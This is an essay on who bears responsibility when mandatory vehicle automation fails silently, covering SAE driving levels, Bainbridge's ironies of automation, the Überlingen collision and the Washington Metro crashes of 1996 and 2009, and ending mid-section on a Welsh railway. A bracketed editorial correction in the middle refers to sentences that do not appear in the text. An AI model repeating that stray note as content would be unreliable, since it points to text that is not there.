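# Who is responsible when required automation fails without warning: human operators and automatic control in transport

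## Operators, automatic control and the question of responsibility

Airliners, ships at sea, many metro trains and a growing number of cars spend much of each journey under automatic control. A machine holds the speed or the course while a person on board watches it, ready to take over. That person usually remains responsible for safety, sometimes under a rule or an employer's instruction that also forbids switching the machine off. If the machine fails without warning, it is hard to decide what the person can fairly be held responsible for.

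How people assign responsibility affects how they record accidents. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which human error still counted as the cause of 60 per cent of maritime accidents that involved an automation failure.

### Operators, controllers and protection systems

An operator is the person in the vehicle, or in charge of it, whose job is to keep it safe. An automated controller sets speed, braking, steering or course itself. A protection system lets a person operate the vehicle and intervenes, or sounds a warning, only when the vehicle passes a limit.

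| | Operator | Automated controller | Protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Train operator in the cab | Automatic train operation, which drives between stations | Automatic train protection, which brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed |
| Road | Driver | Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | Automatic emergency braking |
| Air | Pilot | Autopilot holding height and heading | Ground-proximity warning |
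| Sea | Officer of the watch, in charge of navigation for a shift | Autopilot holding a course | Echo-sounder alarm for shallow water |

Controllers take over part of the operator's work, while protection systems leave it largely unchanged. A driver whose car has emergency braking still steers and brakes all day, and the system may not act for years. A driver who uses lane centring and adaptive cruise control hands over steering and speed control and mostly watches. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for cars, excludes emergency braking from "driving automation" because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

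Engineers call the watching arrangement supervisory control. The operator sets a goal, such as a heading or a speed. The machine measures what the vehicle is doing, compares that with the goal and corrects the difference, over and over, while the operator follows the results and intervenes if they look wrong. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the cost. Someone who has only been watching tends to lose track of the situation, and has to rebuild a picture of it before doing anything useful. That takes time, and there may not be any. (Their evidence is lopsided. Of the 74 studies they reviewed, 41 concern roads and only three concern railways.)

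### Driving levels and grades of train automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the dispute over responsibility is sharpest at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature continuously controls both steering and speed, but it can recognise only some of what happens on the road. The driver must therefore look out for everything else and supervise the feature by watching its performance and correcting it when it acts wrongly. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor". A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the seat need not supervise it, but must take over when it issues a takeover request.

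SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between Level 2 and Level 3. People notice an alarm when it rings, even if they were not watching it beforehand. A Level 3 driver must be ready in the same way, while a Level 2 driver must keep watching.

By definition, therefore, the Level 2 driver is responsible for dealing with a silent failure, one that the system does not report. The carmakers' own trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, accepts this in *Levels of Automation*, which requires the Level 2 driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning".

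At Level 3, the system has to detect its own failures and ask for help in good time. An interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, went further, saying that a Level 3 vehicle must first manage any safety-critical, time-critical situation itself, because handing one to a person "doesn't make sense". Some silent failures still remain with the person, however. Even without a request, SAE International expects the user to respond to an evident fault outside the automated system, such as a burst tyre dragging the car to the left, though not to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. Its wording does not seem to make anyone responsible for catching a fault that a Level 3 system misses in itself while the car still appears to behave normally.

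The levels describe technical roles, and SAE International states that these are not legal roles. The roles depend on the system's design and the instructions to the user, regardless of what the user does. A driver who stops monitoring still has the role of driver "while s/he is neglecting it". A car's Level 2 classification therefore shows that its maker expected the driver to supervise, but it is not evidence that the driver could have kept doing so.

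More drivers will soon be in this position. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own, because the systems are expensive, work in few places and attract few buyers. Liability is also a factor. In the consultancy's simplified account, the manufacturer is liable while Level 3 is active, whereas the driver remains responsible under Level 2. Meanwhile, Level 2 systems are becoming more capable. United Nations rules from January let them start changing lanes or overtaking by themselves, though the driver is still responsible for the result, according to the Hungarian motoring site Vezess in *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026). Safety researchers warned in the same report that it may be unrealistic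 to expect someone to retake control instantly after a long period of passive supervision.

Railways split the work differently. On the Washington Metro, automatic train protection keeps trains apart by sending each one a maximum safe speed through the running rails, and it stops a train well before it would enter an occupied stretch of track. A separate system, automatic train operation, drives the train between stations within that limit, while the operator works the doors, makes announcements and supervises. The railway can use automatic protection without automatic operation, and it did so for years after a collision in 2009, with operators driving by hand. Automatic operation did not return permanently until December 2024, and it reached every line by June 2025.

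The rail industry's grades of automation follow the same division. At Grade 1 a person drives, with a protection system as backup. At Grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, while an operator in the cab handles departures and takes over if something goes wrong. Grade 3 requires a member of staff on board but not at the front, and Grade 4 requires no staff on board. Grade 2 on a railway and Level 2 on a road give people roughly similar roles, though the two scales are unrelated and a road driver has far more to watch.

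### Fail-safe design

Engineers have long designed machines so that a fault leads to the safest available state. This approach suits railways best, because a stopped train is usually safe. In the classic track circuit, a small current in the rails holds a relay closed. A train's wheels divert the current, which releases the relay and turns the signal behind the train red. A broken wire or a dead battery also releases the relay, so the fault stops traffic and people soon learn of it. Fail-safe design therefore reveals many failures that might otherwise go unnoticed.

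Fail-safe design covers only the faults that the designer foresaw. The Washington Metro's train protection system was designed to be fail-safe, but its track-circuit equipment was prone to stray electrical oscillations that could prevent it from detecting a train. Designers also do not apply the principle to everything. They regarded the part of the Metro's system that spaces trains to the timetable as non-vital and did not make it fail-safe.

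A vehicle's safety depends more on its operator when it cannot rely on stopping. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that any control system should shut down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process must instead be stabilised, as with an aircraft in flight, a person or a machine has to keep controlling it through the failure. She saw no useful role for a person in failures that develop within a few seconds. These need an automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Cars fall between these cases. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane is only relatively safe, and up to Level 3 SAE International leaves it mainly to the person to bring the car to a stable stop.

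### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper argues from other people's research, mostly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, wrote a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*. He places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, and recounts that managers, designers and regulators responded to the accident by calling for error-prone operators to be removed from such systems.

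Bainbridge argued that designers cannot remove operators. A designer who distrusts the operator automates as many tasks as he can and leaves the operator those he could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to do these tasks without practice. Manual skills fade with disuse, especially timing and fine adjustment, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. On taking over, he may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or his own actions are causing the oscillation. Knowledge fades as well. Plant operators who controlled by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly after a failure has no time to do this. Yet a failure probably requires unusual actions, and so more skill than normal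 running does. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people trained on manual ones, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the employer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". A good controller also hides a developing fault, because it corrects for the fault until it no longer can. She therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

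In her best-known claim, Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Strauch restates the finding more mildly, saying that the quality of visual monitoring deteriorates after about 30 minutes. The difference matters to much of the argument about blame, because an employer can reasonably ask people to do a task they do less well as the shift goes on, but not an impossible one. Driving also differs from watching a control panel, because a driver has plenty to look at, though most of it is traffic and very little of it shows whether the machine is about to fail.

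*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which follows Bainbridge's line of argument, gives another reason not to treat the operator simply as the weak component. It argues that training, procedures and automation all aim to control the variability of human performance, but few of them would work without that variability.

### Four claims

The problem can now take the form of four claims about an operator and an automated controller:

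1. The operator must use the system.
2. The operator answers for safety.
3. The system may fail without reporting it.
4. People monitor reliable systems poorly.

Each claim has some support. Papadimitriou and colleagues put the human share of causes at more than 90 per cent for road accidents and 80 per cent for aviation accidents, and an employer who believes such figures has a motive to require automation. The Washington Metro required automatic mode at all times from November 1995 until a collision at Shady Grove station the following January. Bainbridge's observation that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component supports the second claim, since a person who is there for safety would seem to have to answer for it. The third holds because no designer foresees every fault. The fourth, in both its strong and mild versions, comes from Bainbridge.

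All four claims could be true of the same cab on the same night. They become harder to accept together if we add that it is unfair to blame people for failing to do what they could not have done.

Most of those who hold the operator responsible reject the fourth claim or accept only its mild form. They can reply that attention does flag, but the employer pays the operator to stay attentive, and an operator who was reading a phone cannot blame the limits of human vigilance. Some accept the fourth claim but reject the added principle. In their view, whoever holds the post is responsible for the vehicle, whatever they could have managed on the day. Both positions have the drawback of holding the operator responsible for failures that no amount of care would have caught.

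Those who think the job requires what people cannot do abandon or narrow the second claim. In their view, the operator is responsible for what a competent person in the same position could have noticed and done, and the designer or employer is responsible for the rest. The risk is that nobody is held responsible for the rest, and that operators who expect to be excused check the system less often.

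The operator cannot give up the first or third claim. Designers can work on the third by making failures obvious, but an alarm can also fail silently, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when it did. Employers and lawmakers control the first. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take hands-on control briefly in every shift, and SAE International's scheme already lets Level 2 drivers decide when to engage the feature. The case for taking that choice away from car drivers looks weak so far. Vezess cites the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as finding that emergency braking is effective, but finding no clear evidence that partial automation alone reduces crashes.

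[Two corrections to the text above, for the editor. The sentence beginning "I think is not needed here" is a drafting error and should read: "Either reply leaves the operator carrying some failures that no amount of care would have caught." The sentence that names *The ironies of human factors* twice should begin: "A later paper in Bainbridge's line, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), adds a reason".]

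## When operators are required to use the automation

Required automation can mean that a law requires a vehicle to have a system, that an employer requires the operator to keep it on, or that a rule requires the operator to follow its instructions. These requirements leave operators with very different amounts of choice, and it is hard to hold operators responsible for choices they did not have.

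### Fitted systems and binding commands

Since July 2024, Regulation 2019/2144 has required every new car sold in the European Union to have intelligent speed assistance. The system determines the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, it gives a warning through sound, vibration or the accelerator pedal, and some versions reduce engine power instead. The driver can always override the system by pressing harder on the pedal. The driver can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

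The manufacturer must fit the system, and the driver still chooses the speed. If the camera misreads a sign, the driver loses a reminder or gets a false one, but he can still see the sign. Holding him responsible for speeding is therefore about as fair as it was before cars had the system.

Airline pilots have much less choice about collision-avoidance commands. The standard system, TCAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how closely they will pass. If the estimated gap is too small, it issues a spoken command to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots still move the controls themselves, whereas the software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved part of the tail directly. But the system depends on neither crew doing the opposite of what it hears.

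On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany, under a controller in Zurich who was covering two workstations alone. He noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

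In its 2004 report, the German accident investigation bureau listed the Tupolev crew's descent and the controller's late reaction among the immediate causes. It also found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid. The crew therefore broke a requirement that nobody had stated clearly, and they had only seconds to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

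The International Civil Aviation Organization now requires pilots to follow a TCAS command at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots can still give priority to a stall or ground warning. Under the organisation's procedures, once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow a command, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft affected, because he can no longer direct it. The Washington Metro did not reduce its operators' responsibility in this way when it required them to use automatic control.

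### The notice of 17 November 1995

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), Metro trains normally ran automatically, but operators also drove them by hand. They did so in bad weather, when a rule limited them to 25 mph on entering a station. From 1988 they drove by hand once a week to stay in practice, and from 1991 they did so on the first trip each morning, when the rails might be damp or workers might have left tools on the track.

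In four wet days in November 1995, the trains developed an unusual number of flat spots on their wheels, which locked brakes often cause. One group of engineers blamed hand driving and recommended limiting it in winter storms. The director of engineering wanted more tests first and did not pass the recommendation to top management. Managers ended hand driving anyway. On 17 November the superintendent of the control centre issued a notice that barred his controllers from authorising it except in an emergency. Three days later a memorandum to operators cancelled the weekly practice and the morning trip.

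The managers had held only a few undocumented trials of automatic running in bad weather. The safety office took no part in the decision. Its director did not know of the change beforehand, nor did the Metro's general manager or an instructor who trained the operators.

Trains soon overran station platforms more often. The Metro recorded 14 overruns in the first 17 days of November, 49 in the remaining 13 days and 85 in December. Rain is a poor explanation for the November rise, since 3.40 inches of rain and snow fell before the change and only 1.37 inches in the rest of the month. The NTSB acknowledged that other factors might have contributed, but it found no sign that officials, who regarded an overrun as an inconvenience to passengers, had noticed the increase.

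The notice does not seem to have reduced flat wheels either. The NTSB counted 82 in the six weeks before the change and 92 in the six weeks after. This comparison leaves out the week of the change, which had 76, so it is a little unfair to the managers. The rate fell from its peak, but not below its level before the increase.

### Train T-111

Snow reached the northern end of the Red Line on the evening of 6 January 1996. Controllers could no longer tell operators to drive manually, so they had to slow trains by sending a lower speed setting, which a train could receive only at a station. Under an instruction issued two days earlier, they were to use the most restrictive setting only at stations where a train had already overrun. One of the two Red Line controllers told investigators that he asked several times between 10:00 and 10:30 p.m. for permission to let operators switch to manual,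 and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them.

The operator of train T-111, a 48-year-old former bus driver, had worked his first shift on the trains on 1 November, so the new rule had applied for about three-quarters of his time in the job. At 10:27 p.m. he reported that his train had overrun Twinbrook station by all four cars, although its speed setting had limited it to 44 mph. The controller told him to skip the station and continue in automatic. Four minutes later the operator reported overrunning Rockville, the next station, by one car. The controller told him to keep the first car's doors closed and let passengers use the other three.

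This instruction raised the train's speed limit, which neither man intended. A train lost its speed setting when its doors opened and regained it when they closed, but only if the whole train was within the station. T-111's first car was outside, so the train left Rockville with a limit of 75 mph, the highest the protection system allowed on that stretch, instead of 59 mph.

The operator noticed immediately and radioed at 10:35 that his console showed 75 for both the permitted speed and the system's target speed. The controller told him to stay in automatic and explained that the overrun at Rockville had caused the reading. About a minute later the operator reported "75/75/75", meaning that the train had reached that speed, and the controller acknowledged the report. At 10:37, as the train approached Shady Grove, the last station on the line, the controller asked whether the speed had dropped.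 The operator answered, "It's down to 35/35."

The answer reassured the controller, although it probably should not have. The operator's earlier pairs of figures had given the permitted speed and the target speed, and the train was still going more than 50 mph. The controller later said he felt that the system was doing its job and that he had no emergency in which he could overrule it and "put my job on the line". The train ran through the station and hit an empty standby train on the same track at between 22 and 29 mph. The collision killed the operator, but his two passengers were unhurt.

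### The braking distances

A train that slows at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). With speeds in miles per hour and braking rates in miles per hour per second (mph/s), multiplying the result by 1.467 gives the distance in feet. T-111 began braking about 2,822 feet from its stopping point at the platform and 3,422 feet from the parked train.

| Braking rate | Distance to stop from 75 mph | Distance to stop from 59 mph |
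|---|---|---|
| 1.65 mph/s, the minimum that the signal designers assumed | 2,500 ft | 1,550 ft |
| 1.06 to 1.14 mph/s, the NTSB's estimate for T-111 | 3,630 to 3,910 ft | 2,250 to 2,420 ft |
| 0.88 mph/s, the minimum in the brake specification for very slippery rails | 4,690 ft | 2,900 ft |

The signal designers had assumed that a train would always brake at 1.65 mph/s or better, which is three-quarters of the normal full rate. At that rate, a train doing 75 mph stops at the platform with about 300 feet to spare. But the specification for the cars' anti-slide equipment allowed a rate as low as 0.88 mph/s on very slippery rails, at which the same train would stop more than 1,200 feet past where the standby train stood. T-111 braked harder than this minimum but still could not stop in time.

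By the same calculation, T-111 would have stopped at the platform if it had been travelling at 59 mph and braked at the rate it actually achieved. Even at 0.88 mph/s, it would have run about 80 feet too far and stopped well short of the parked train. The collision therefore probably would not have happened without the jump to 75 mph.

These figures are approximate because brakes do not slow a train at a constant rate, and the Metro's were weaker at high speed. They agree reasonably well with the NTSB's tests on wetted rails, in which an identical train took between 3,353 and 4,588 feet to stop from 75 mph.

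Investigators found that the signals and the train control system worked as designed, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), its letter to the Metro after the accident, adds that the train's brakes had no defect. The cars and signals each met their own specifications, but the two specifications were incompatible. No part of the control system checked whether a train was slowing as fast as it should. The operator's console showed the excessive speed, but not that the train could no longer stop in the distance left. This was a silent failure because the system had reached a limit and did not report it.

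### Ultimate responsibility without the controls

A Metro operator in automatic mode could stop the train or ask the control centre for permission to drive by hand, which the centre could give only in an emergency. He could not decide on his own to enter the station slowly, as the old bad-weather rule would have required.

The Metro's Rule 3.1 nonetheless gave operators "the ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety. If anyone of any rank told an operator to do something that would endanger passengers, the operator had to stop the train and wait until he was satisfied that it was safe to go on.

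There is a fair case for holding the operator of T-111 to this rule. He knew the rails were slippery because he had overrun two stations in a row, the first by a whole train length from no more than 44 mph. The instructor said she had told him that trains were never to exceed 59 mph, and that he should have stopped when he saw a higher figure. The NTSB agreed that both he and the controller had time to stop the train. On this view, the requirement to use automatic mode does not excuse him, because nobody had forbidden him to stop.

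But rule 3.1 applied only if the operator could tell that his instructions were dangerous. He had reported the speed twice, and the control centre had correctly explained it and told him to continue. He did not know about the mismatch in the braking figures, and the managers who wrote the rule had not understood its importance. The Metro's general superintendent for rail transportation told investigators that a train could safely exceed 59 mph if the automatic system allowed it. A board on the control centre's wall gave 59 mph as the systemwide limit, but the centre's superintendent had instructions to let trains continue at 75.

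By the time the operator could see the danger himself, it was almost certainly too late to stop. In the NTSB's tests, the lights of a parked train became visible from 1,134 feet away. Assuming a constant braking rate, T-111 was still going 46 to 48 mph at that point and needed at least another 1,340 feet to stop. Emergency braking could have saved him only if the wheels had gripped the rails much better.

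The notice let the controller authorise manual driving in an emergency, but nobody had told controllers how to recognise one early. If the first clear sign was a train failing to stop, it was too late to switch to manual. The NTSB afterwards asked the Metro for "unambiguous, clear guidelines" on when to stop trains. It concluded in its letter that the controllers, and to some degree their immediate supervisors, were responsible for running the trains but "lacked the authority" and the procedures to do so.

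The NTSB found that the probable cause was a series of failures by the Metro's management and board. They had required automatic running in all weathers before they understood the system's limits, and had not let control-centre staff and other operating employees use their own judgement. They had also failed to enforce a ban on leaving standby trains on the arrival track. Managers had given that instruction only by word of mouth, and a supervisor at Shady Grove had heard of it only in passing. The finding of probable cause did not determine the operator's duty to his passengers or change rule 3.1, but it is hard to reconcile with treating him as the person finally responsible.

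### The Metro's rule since 1996

Four weeks after the collision, the Metro issued an order that restated rule 3.1 and required operators, in bad weather, to check at every platform that the target speed was no higher than 49 mph. If it was higher, they had to tell the control centre, and the controller had to stop the train and send it on to the next station under manual control. An operator who could not reach the control centre had to stop. This was fairer than rule 3.1 alone because it relied on a number operators could read on the console, rather than on their judgement of a braking margin nobody had shown them.

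After the 2009 collision near Fort Totten, the Metro instead banned automatic mode, and operators could get into trouble for using it. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the railway, describes two such cases in *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024). In March 2023 an operator switched to automatic, ate in the cab and overran a station by one and a half cars. The operator cited curiosity, and later admitted having also used automatic mode to rest tired hands. A year later another operator ran an empty train through seven stations in automatic, also out of curiosity.

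Overruns continued when manual driving was the approved mode. The Metro reported 144 in 2023 and 155 in the first nine months of 2024. There were about 400 a year in the mid-1990s, but the railway has changed too much since then for the difference to be strong evidence of which mode is better.

In October 2024 the WMSC reported that the Metro's draft plan for ending the ban would keep manual driving for several situations where it was the safest mode, such as slippery rails in severe weather. The Metro had abolished roughly the same practice in November 1995.

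Operators are now required to use automatic mode again. WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement At or Near Shady Grove Station and Union Station* (2026) quotes the current rule, 8.17.6, which states that automatic mode "shall be used when carrying revenue customers" unless the controller authorises another mode or a general order specifies one. An operator still cannot change mode on his own judgement. As worded, however, the rule does not require the controller to find an emergency first, so it would have allowed the control centre to put T-111 under manual control in January 1996.

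The commission cited the rule against an operator who switched to manual without permission near Union Station on 28 March 2025. The case gives little support to the view that operators should choose the mode themselves. The controller had removed the train's speed commands after failing to reach the operator by radio. The operator then entered a mode meant for moving past such a stop, without calling in, and drove about 666 feet. The operator admitted not checking whether another train was ahead.

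### The case for mandates

The managers who banned manual driving in 1995 believed, with some evidence, that automatic running was the safest mode they had. The NTSB accepted that people, not the automatic system, had caused most of the Metro's accidents and incidents since it opened. The railway's only earlier fatal accident, in 1982, happened under manual control. A supervisor trying to back a train out of a wrong turning did not realise that one car had derailed, and pulled it into a concrete wall, killing three passengers. Before Shady Grove, the Metro knew of no train under automatic control that had run beyond its protected stretch of track.

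This evidence supports compulsory protection more strongly than compulsory automatic driving. On the Metro, the protection system also guarded against excessive speed in manual mode, so banning manual driving added no protection against speeding. The ban took away operators' control of the train and the practice they needed to drive when the automatic system could not.

Requiring operators to keep a protection system on is easier to justify, because they still drive and lose only the freedom to exceed its limits. They may also switch it off if they are allowed to. Egypt's automatic train control is only a protection system, despite its name. After a collision at Sohag killed at least 19 people in 2021, the transport minister, Kamel El Wazir, admitted that the drivers of both trains had turned it off, as The National's *Egypt's Transport Minister admits to mistakes after deadly train crash*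 (2026) recalls.

On 8 November 2026, train 134, from Giza to Fayoum, ran into the back of a stationary train near El Ayyat, south of Cairo, killing seven people, including its driver. Prosecutors announced the next day that technical examinations showed the driver had disabled the device, according to The National's *Egypt detains rail staff as inquiry unearths safety failures before deadly crash* (2026). They did not suggest a reason. They also said that a controller and a stationmaster had admitted failing to watch a signal panel, and that the controller had altered the signalling log.

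Egyptian experts disagreed about the driver. Sada El-Balad's *أستاذ نقل يكشف مفاجأة* reports that Hassan Mahdi, a professor of transport at Ain Shams University, blamed human error and said the crash would not have happened if the driver had left the device on. Salah Mangoud, a former head of technical inspection at the railway, said on television that he did not believe the driver had disabled the device deliberately. In remarks Sada El-Balad also carried, he said that only the technical results could settle the matter. He added that disabling the device brings up a notice in the control tower. If he is right and the notice appeared, someone other than the driver could also have known that the train was running without protection.

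Omar (2026), in *النيابة تكلف لجنة هندسة القاهرة بفحص جهاز التحكم الآلي بقطار حادث العياط*, reported on 11 November that prosecutors had asked a committee of Cairo University engineers whether the train's automatic control device was working at the time of the crash, what was wrong with it if it was not, and who was supposed to maintain it. The answers could change the driver's share of the responsibility considerably. A driver who switches off a working device to save time removes his passengers' protection for no good reason. If the device was faulty and kept stopping the train, the people who maintained it and sent the train out bear more of the responsibility, though the driver would still have had to report the fault and slow down.

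Time pressure is a plausible motive for disabling the device, but nobody has yet shown that it played a part in this crash. In Sky News Arabia's *حادث العياط يكشف ثغرات منظومة أمان قطارات مصر*, Mahdi said that the device's interventions can delay trains, and that the railway should deal with the causes of delay instead of letting timetables become an excuse for disabling it. The railway's management has felt the same pressure. The National reports that El Wazir had earlier admitted allowing a partial suspension of the system because passengers complained of delays. After the El Ayyat crash, he told parliament that the suspension happened only once, during heavy rain, when trains could run at no more than 15 km/h.

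Staff who disable the device without authorisation or outside approved procedures can now be dismissed, according to Sada El-Balad's *كامل الوزير*. The penalty may deter drivers who want to make up time, but it does not fix faulty devices, and it gives drivers who switch off a faulty device a reason to keep quiet about it.

Mahdi also wants digital monitoring that detects any attempt to isolate the device during a journey, and a way to stop trains from continuing in unsafe conditions. A railway can hardly remove the switch, because a fault in the protection system could then leave a train stuck between stations. The Washington Metro kept such a switch in the cab under a seal, for use only when faulty equipment made the other modes unusable. Metro officials found the seal intact in the wreck of T-111, so they could rule out that the operator had cut off the protection.

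## Failures that the system does not report

When a system fails silently, the operator can detect it only from other evidence, such as the view ahead or a second instrument. How much blame the operator deserves for missing the failure depends on what that evidence was and how much time there was to act on it. A train operator in Washington in 2009 had a few seconds to act, while the officers of a cruise ship in 1995 had at least ten hours.

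### What counts as a silent failure

A failure is announced if the system sounds an alarm, hands back control or stops the vehicle, and silent if the operator gets no such sign. Engineers use "fail-silent" differently, for a component that stops giving output when it fails, as a dead battery in a classic track circuit does. This is often a good thing, and it causes a silent failure only if nothing reacts to the missing output.

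A system can also fail without warning when nothing is broken. At Shady Grove, the train passed a limit that no display showed. Better self-checks would not have helped, because there was no fault to detect. No one could program a warning about the limit until someone knew it existed.

A failure can also be silent to the operator even though it leaves a record. A computer may log an error message, or mark its data as invalid for another machine to read, while the operator's display looks normal. The equipment left such records in all three cases below.

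### How a fault gets past the checks

Most automatic systems check themselves continually. The equipment takes a reading, compares it with a range of acceptable values and raises an alarm if the reading falls outside the range. A fault can get past this in several ways:

- The check tests whether the data have the right form, but not whether they are true.
- One sensor or program supplies both the controller and whatever is supposed to check the controller.
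- The display shows what the machine has commanded or calculated, and not what has actually happened.
- A restart wipes data that the display still shows as loaded.

A thermometer stuck at 20°C passes any test that checks only whether 20°C is a plausible temperature. A second display does not reveal the fault if it takes its reading from the same thermometer.

### Fort Totten, 2009

The Washington Metro's track circuits work on the same principle as the classic kind, but a transmitter sends a coded audio signal through the rails to a receiver. If the receiver detects a signal of the right strength and pattern, the control system treats the track as clear. The receiver cannot test whether the signal came through the rails.

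The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes such a failure in a 738-foot track circuit north of Fort Totten station. Early on 17 June 2009, a crew finished replacing one of the circuit's parts with one from a different manufacturer. To get the circuit working, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. At that setting, the transmitter produced stray pulses that reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses were synchronised with the coded signal, so the receiver accepted them, and the circuit showed clear track while a train was standing on it. In later tests, the fault disappeared when technicians raised the power to 60 per cent or lowered it to 30.

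The circuit missed almost every train for the next five days. An undetected train received no speed commands, so its console showed a permitted speed of 0 mph as a fail-safe. Most trains coasted into the next circuit, where they received commands again. The NTSB found no record that any operator had reported losing speed commands there, probably because operators would get the same 0 mph reading when following another train closely.

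On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 entered the circuit at about 25 mph, slowly enough to stop inside it. Its operator assumed that the train ahead was holding him up. Train 112, behind it, had also stopped. About 17 seconds later, by the NTSB's calculation, train 112's speed command went from 0 back to 55 mph and the train accelerated automatically. It hit the back of train 214 at about 49 mph, killing nine people, including the operator of train 112.

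The operator of train 214 was driving by hand, although the Metro then required automatic mode. He preferred to choose his own stopping point at platforms, and he cited the rule that gave operators final responsibility for their passengers. The NTSB concluded that he had broken the operating rules, but also that the circuit was failing to detect trains in either mode. A train in automatic mode could have entered the circuit just as slowly in heavy traffic.

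### The view from train 112

A curve and a fence hid train 214 when train 112 started moving again. In tests with similar trains, investigators found that the operator could have seen part of the stationary train from about 1,180 feet away. She could not have seen its whole rear, with both red lights, until she was 470 feet away. If she had braked at that moment, her train would still have hit the other at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, it would have hit at about 44 mph.

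The operator of Train 112 pressed the emergency brake button, but her train had no data recorder, so the NTSB could not determine when. The estimated collision speed of 49 mph suggests that she pressed it more than three seconds after the other train came into full view, if the estimates are that precise.

The NTSB's figures imply that a train travelling at 55 mph needed roughly 550 to 600 feet to stop in an emergency, so the operator would probably have stopped in time if she had braked within about seven seconds of first glimpsing the other train. But at first she could see only part of a train on a curve, during rush hour, on a line where trains often ran close together. The automatic system normally slowed her train in that situation. As the NTSB pointed out, she had no reason to act until she realised both that the other train was stationary and that hers was not braking. Seven seconds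 was very little time to realise both, especially as the system had just stopped her train correctly.

In June 2005, a circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn had also failed to detect stopped trains. The operators of two successive trains, both in automatic mode, saw a train ahead and braked, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short by their own estimates. Watching the track therefore helped even in automatic mode, but this does not show that the operator of train 112 could have stopped in time, since sight lines and closing speeds differ from place to place.

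### Who else could have found the fault

The Metro nearly failed to learn from the Rosslyn incident. The first operator thought he had a problem with his speed commands and reported that. About an hour and a half later, an engineer discussing a different fault overheard somebody mention the emergency braking and asked for the data. Engineers replaced the whole circuit without finding a definite cause. They also told technicians to test circuits in the middle as well as at the transmitter end, because a circuit could work at its ends and still fail to detect a train in between.

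None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the Fort Totten collision was familiar with this procedure. On 17 June, after the new part was installed, technicians on a routine inspection placed a test wire across the rails ten feet from the transmitter to imitate a train's wheels. The circuit detected the wire, so they considered the circuit safe. After the collision, investigators placed a wire across the middle of the circuit, and the circuit did not detect it. The leader of the installation crew recalled testing at three points, but the records were too erratic to confirm this. Her crew had seen the circuit flickering between "occupied" and "clear" with no train present, and reported it. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision.

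Controllers had some evidence on their screens too. The Metro's computer raised an alarm whenever a circuit seemed to show a train that was not there or to miss one that was. It raised about 8,000 of these alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. The Metro classed them as minor, and the computer deleted any that nobody had acknowledged within a minute. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision.

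The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the faulty circuit and the Metro's failure to use the better test routinely across the system. A technician who followed the manufacturer's own maintenance procedures would not have found the stray pulses either. In late 2009, the Metro tested 1,482 circuits and found similar oscillations in 290 of them, though only eight had signals strong enough to need correcting.

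### The Cambrian line, 2017

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales run without lineside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its permitted speed by radio, a screen in the cab displays it, and equipment on board enforces it. Temporary speed limits reach the driver in the same way, so the railway puts up no signs for them. In October 2017 there were seven temporary limits, all on the coastal branch, to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

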